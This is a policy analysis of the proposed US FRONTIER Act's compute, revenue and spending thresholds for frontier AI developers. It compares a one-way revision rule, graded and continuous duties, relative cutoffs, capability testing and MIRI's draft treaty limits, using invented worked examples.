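Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone piece of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Any company that starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations becomes a "frontier developer", and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. To reach either of the two higher tiers, a developer must pass thresholds for both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. It repeats the calculation on the first day of each month.

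| Tier | Money tests over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each new or substantially changed model when deploying it; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration and a fee; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
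| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, so a developer can pass by following a weak one that meets the government's minimum rules. A verifier judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, and the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, calls verification the bill's core feature. Each developer would choose its own verifier, but the Commerce Department would license only organisations that are independent of the AI industry.

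Some parts of the bill aren't graded. The Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. But only the verifiers would have a duty to refer such a risk to the Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies and objects that the early-warning system covers only those companies.

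The FRONTIER Act hasn't become law, and PRIA's legislative tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act*, lists it as introduced, with no recorded votes. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor was pushing for a committee session on it in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November, three other House members outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's duties for frontier developers but gives no cutoffs. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on transparency, audits and incident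 reporting for catastrophic risk.

### The dollar figures

Neither the bill's definitions nor the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the dollar amounts. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, as arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". His argument supports having tiers, but it would support a spending cutoff of $500 million or $3 billion just as well as one of $1 billion. The sponsors may have chosen round numbers that left a handful of companies in the top tier.

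The bill's revenue threshold for large developers, $50 million, is much lower than the one in the state laws. California and New York use $500 million a year, or $1.5 billion over three years, which is 30 times the bill's figure. A company that earns $100 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI development would be below the states' threshold but in the bill's large tier.

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft had a revenue test even for frontier developers. The Canary Institute had complained that a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train the most advanced models and have no obligations. The bill fixes this in the lowest tier, which depends on compute alone, and Canary welcomes the spending test as a way to catch companies with modest revenue and enormous budgets. However, a laboratory that spends $12 billion and earns $40 million would still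 have only the lightest duties, because it fails the revenue test. It would be in the top tier if passing either test were enough.

### Rules for revising a cutoff

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who can change the compute and monetary thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. The relevant factors include better algorithms and hardware, training costs, inflation and the effect on the companies covered. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds and publish a decision with reasons. Any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

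This is a better revision rule than most because it ties the cutoffs to danger and requires somebody to explain them, but it includes no method for weighing false inclusion against false exclusion. The larger problem is that the Under Secretary can only raise the cutoffs, although better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute cutoff. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls ninefold in the two years between reviews. The Under Secretary would have to consider that drop but could not lower the cutoff in response.

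| Scheme | Who can change the cutoff | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce Department | Up or down |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Up or down |
| Classified cyber test | US security officials, without public notice | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only |

Allowing an agency only to raise the line stops it from extending its own reach and assures small developers that the line won't be lowered to cover them. But the bill also protects them by requiring the Under Secretary to invite public comment, publish reasons and wait 180 days, and those steps would work equally well for a lower line. The one-way rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the Under Secretary raised the line to 10^27 and a dangerous model then appeared at 5 × 10^26, Congress would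 probably have to pass a new law to cover it. Canary proposes reversing the rule so that the line can come down.

Reviews also need staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, lists revising the thresholds among the new office's many jobs. Canary adds that the bill appropriates no money for the office and lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary for no fixed term. The fee on large developers would pay only for the registration system.

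### One jump or four steps

To test whether splitting the duties helps, suppose, with invented figures, that one rule imposes $10 million in compliance costs at 10^26 FLOP, while another imposes $2.5 million at 10^26 FLOP and a further $2.5 million at each of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that a developer loses $1 million in profit for every 10^24 FLOP it cuts from a planned run.

Under the single jump, a developer gains by shrinking any planned run that exceeds the line by up to 10^25 FLOP. Under the four steps, it gains only if the run exceeds the nearest line below it by up to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. These four ranges total 10^25 FLOP, so if planned runs are spread evenly, about the same number of developers shrink their models under either rule, but the average reduction is a quarter as large under the four steps.

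The result changes if the first cuts are cheap, as they were for the French firms that stopped at 49 workers. Suppose that cutting x × 10^24 FLOP costs $100,000 × x². A developer would still cut up to 10^25 FLOP to avoid a $10 million cost, because 100,000 × 10² is 10 million, but would now cut up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid a $2.5 million cost, because 100,000 × 5² is 2.5 million. The four ranges now add up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and twice as many developers shrink their models.

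Similarly, if measurement error puts two developers on the wrong side of each line, the single jump leaves two misplaced and the four steps leave eight.

| | One $10 million jump | Four $2.5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most that a developer can save by staying under a line | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Planned sizes affected, if every cut costs the same | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Planned sizes affected, if first cuts are cheap | 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
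| Developers misplaced by measurement error | 2 | 8 |
| Compliance cost misplaced in total | $20 million | $20 million |

In this example, steps therefore spread the cost of measurement error over more companies without reducing the total. That helps if a start-up could survive a mistaken bill of $2.5 million but not one of $10 million. A regulator could also face eight disputes instead of two, with less at stake in each.

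If a dangerous model is placed one tier too low, its developer still has most of the duties, whereas under a single cutoff, a developer whose model falls below it has none. This safety benefit depends on whether the duties work separately. For example, a verifier is of little use if the developer has no framework to examine, so the order in which duties are added matters. The FRONTIER Act handles this by making the duties cumulative.

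### A continuous schedule

With enough steps in the schedule, obligations rise almost continuously with compute. Suppose a developer owed $100,000 worth of testing for every 10^24 FLOP above 10^26. A model at 1.01 × 10^26 would require $100,000 of testing, and one at 2 × 10^26 would require $10 million. If cutting 10^24 FLOP costs $1 million in profit, no developer would shrink a model to save $100,000. Small measurement errors would also have small consequences, and nobody would have to argue about whether a model was above or below a cutoff.

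Income tax is a graded obligation. A higher bracket's rate applies only to the income above the line, so moving into that bracket doesn't by itself reduce take-home pay. A government can divide a duty to pay money as finely as it likes, but many AI duties can't be divided. A developer either reports a safety incident or doesn't, and publishing 40% of a framework wouldn't be useful. Courts and companies also need to know whether someone has broken a rule, which is easier to establish for "hire an auditor every year" than for a formula with several inputs.

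Fees, days of audit, the number of test questions and the time between reports could all vary smoothly. The FRONTIER Act has a small example in its top tier, where each verifier decides how often to report based on how severe the developer's risks are and how fast they change, but must report at least every six months. This relies on professional judgment rather than a formula. A formula would still need a starting point and a slope, and somebody would have to justify a fee of $100,000 per 10^24 FLOP over one of $50,000. With a slope, the choice of numbers matters less near any one value, but the total burden still depends on it.

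### Regulating the developer

Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and proposes building the rules around the large companies that develop the most powerful models. Supervisors would look at the whole business, much as they do in insurance and finance, where risky products also change quickly. Carnegie argues that dangerous decisions often aren't about one model. A company's security against theft, its unreleased models and its use of AI in its own research all matter. A company also couldn't escape the rules by training two smaller models instead of one large one. Carnegie also doubts that regulators could keep the triggers for model-based rules up to date.

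Money measures the size of a business, but a small company can train a dangerous model. This problem grows with time because, on the figures given earlier, better algorithms cut the compute needed for an ability by a factor of three each year, and cheaper hardware cuts the cost of each operation by a factor of about 1.4. Training that costs $1 billion now would therefore cost about $57 million in two years. The leading companies would probably still be above a $1 billion line because they keep spending more, but companies that catch up with today's models could be far below it.

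Supporters of developer-based rules can reply that new dangers will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most, and that other laws can deal with the rest. The same early-warning argument supports a compute threshold, and it has the same limit there. The FRONTIER Act's hybrid seems more sensible than either approach alone, because a small company that trains a very large model still has to report on it.

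Spending is also hard to define. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball counts spending on frontier AI research that appears under standard US accounting rules, excluding some general overhead. Auditors already check figures of that kind. The FRONTIER Act counts money "paid or incurred" for AI development however the company books it, so a company can't stay under the line by changing its accounting treatment. But someone still has to decide what the money was for. If a cloud company buys a $4 billion data centre and uses about a quarter of it for training, the amount attributed to AI development could be just above or just below $1 billion.

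A developer-based rule therefore still has an arbitrary cutoff, set in dollars instead of operations. Companies already have to track the dollar amount, but it is less closely connected to what a model can do.

### A cutoff relative to the largest training run

A draft AI bill by Anthropic, which became public in October 2026, treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

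A relative cutoff avoids this by covering only models whose training runs are within, say, a factor of ten of the largest so far. On Kumar and Manning's forecasts, this would keep the caseload fairly steady. A regulator could announce the cutoff each January and hold it for the year so that developers can plan. It would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, but it could collect that figure in confidence and publish only the cutoff.

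The rule's weakness is that a model can leave the tier without becoming any safer. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a new model as large as today's largest would be exempt after about 20 months. One company could also loosen the rules for all its rivals by training a single enormous model.

Defenders can answer that society adapts to older abilities, but this is true of some dangers more than others. Companies can patch software flaws that a model finds, but people don't become less vulnerable to a new virus because two years have passed. A relative cutoff is therefore a good way to direct a regulator's attention to the newest models but a poor test of whether a model is safe. The factor of ten is still arbitrary, but it goes out of date much more slowly than 10^25 does.

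### Compute first, then capability tests

Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler propose using it only to choose which models to test. The heavy duties would then depend on the test results. An invented example shows what testing adds. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and a compute cutoff catches 90 of those and 270 of the 900 harmless ones. Capability tests then correctly identify 81 of the 90 dangerous models and wrongly flag 54 of the 270 harmless ones.

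With the earlier 19-to-1 weighting of the two errors, the totals are as follows.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models in the strict tier | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff alone | 10 | 270 | 460 |
| Compute cutoff, then tests | 19 | 54 | 415 |
| Lower compute cutoff, then tests | 10 | 108 | 298 |

Adding tests greatly reduces false inclusion, but it nearly doubles the number of dangerous models missed, because either the compute cutoff or the test can now miss a model. The table's last row shows that lowering the compute cutoff can remedy this, until it catches all 100 dangerous models along with 540 harmless ones. The regulator would then have to test 640 models instead of 360. That is worth doing if testing a model costs less than about 40% as much as wrongly putting it in the strict tier.

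This arrangement makes the compute number less important, since a harmless model above it faces only a test. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires a large developer's framework to identify the "risk thresholds" it uses to decide whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe. But the bill lets the developer pick those thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary has yet to write. The hard choice becomes where to set the pass mark instead of the FLOP cutoff, and the pass mark has all the elicitation and sampling problems that affect company policies. A test result is more closely tied to the danger than a compute estimate, which is a real improvement, but it comes later, so it can't govern how a developer trains the model.

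### Starting from a tolerable risk

Koessler and colleagues describe a method that derives a cutoff from an acceptable level of risk, though for now they would use it only to inform the choice of cutoff. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody uses a given model to carry out a catastrophic biological attack. If 20 groups a year would try, each one's chance of success has to stay below about 1 in 200,000. If experts estimate that the chance is 1 in 2 million when a model scores 40% on a virology test, and that it rises tenfold with every 20 points, the cutoff belongs at 60%, where the chance reaches 1 in 200,000.

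The objection is roughly that every number in that example is invented. The cutoff falls to 40% if 200 groups would try, and rises to 80% if the government will accept a chance of 1 in 1,000. Experts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about how many groups would try, so people might be able to derive almost any cutoff they already favoured.

The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues propose should work well for their own example, phishing, because it is common enough that a bad estimate would show up in the data fairly soon. Catastrophes are so rare that a government could use a badly wrong estimate for decades without noticing.

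Even so, this kind of derivation lets critics say which assumption is wrong, which they can't do with an unexplained 5%. It replaces one arbitrary number with several estimates that evidence could in principle improve, plus a risk tolerance, which is a political choice.

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers make that choice without a number. A very large developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Taken literally, this test sets no limit on the risk. If a verifier valued a model's benefits at $200 billion and a catastrophe at $1 trillion, a 19% chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, because the expected loss would be $190 billion. Verifiers would presumably not approve that, but they could disagree widely about less extreme cases.

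### Treaty limits far below today's models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

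MIRI places the limit this low because the agreement is meant to halt progress towards superhuman AI, and because better training methods will keep making smaller runs more capable. The limit works as a guard band. At the same threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, a run of 10^24 FLOP would not match Grok-3, which took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, for about five and a half years. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which would make the margin last longer if countries could enforce the restriction.

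The draft would also require countries to register and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Under Jack Clark's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could quickly break the ban with a hidden cluster just under the limit.

The ban would do enormous harm through false inclusion. At Clark's prices, 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1 million, so the ban would apply to ordinary companies with no interest in superhuman AI. A ban is also the heaviest duty a tier can impose, and heavy duties normally call for a high cutoff. MIRI's position fits the cost-of-error rule only because MIRI considers missing a dangerous run so much worse than stopping a harmless one. If it is a million times as bad, and a ban would prevent the harm, a ban is justified once the chance of danger exceeds about one in a million. People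 who think extinction is far less likely than MIRI does, or who doubt that countries could enforce a ban, will reject both the limit and the reasoning.

The reasoning supports a limit well below today's models, but not 10^24 FLOP specifically. At the same rate of improvement, a limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would shorten the margin by one year.
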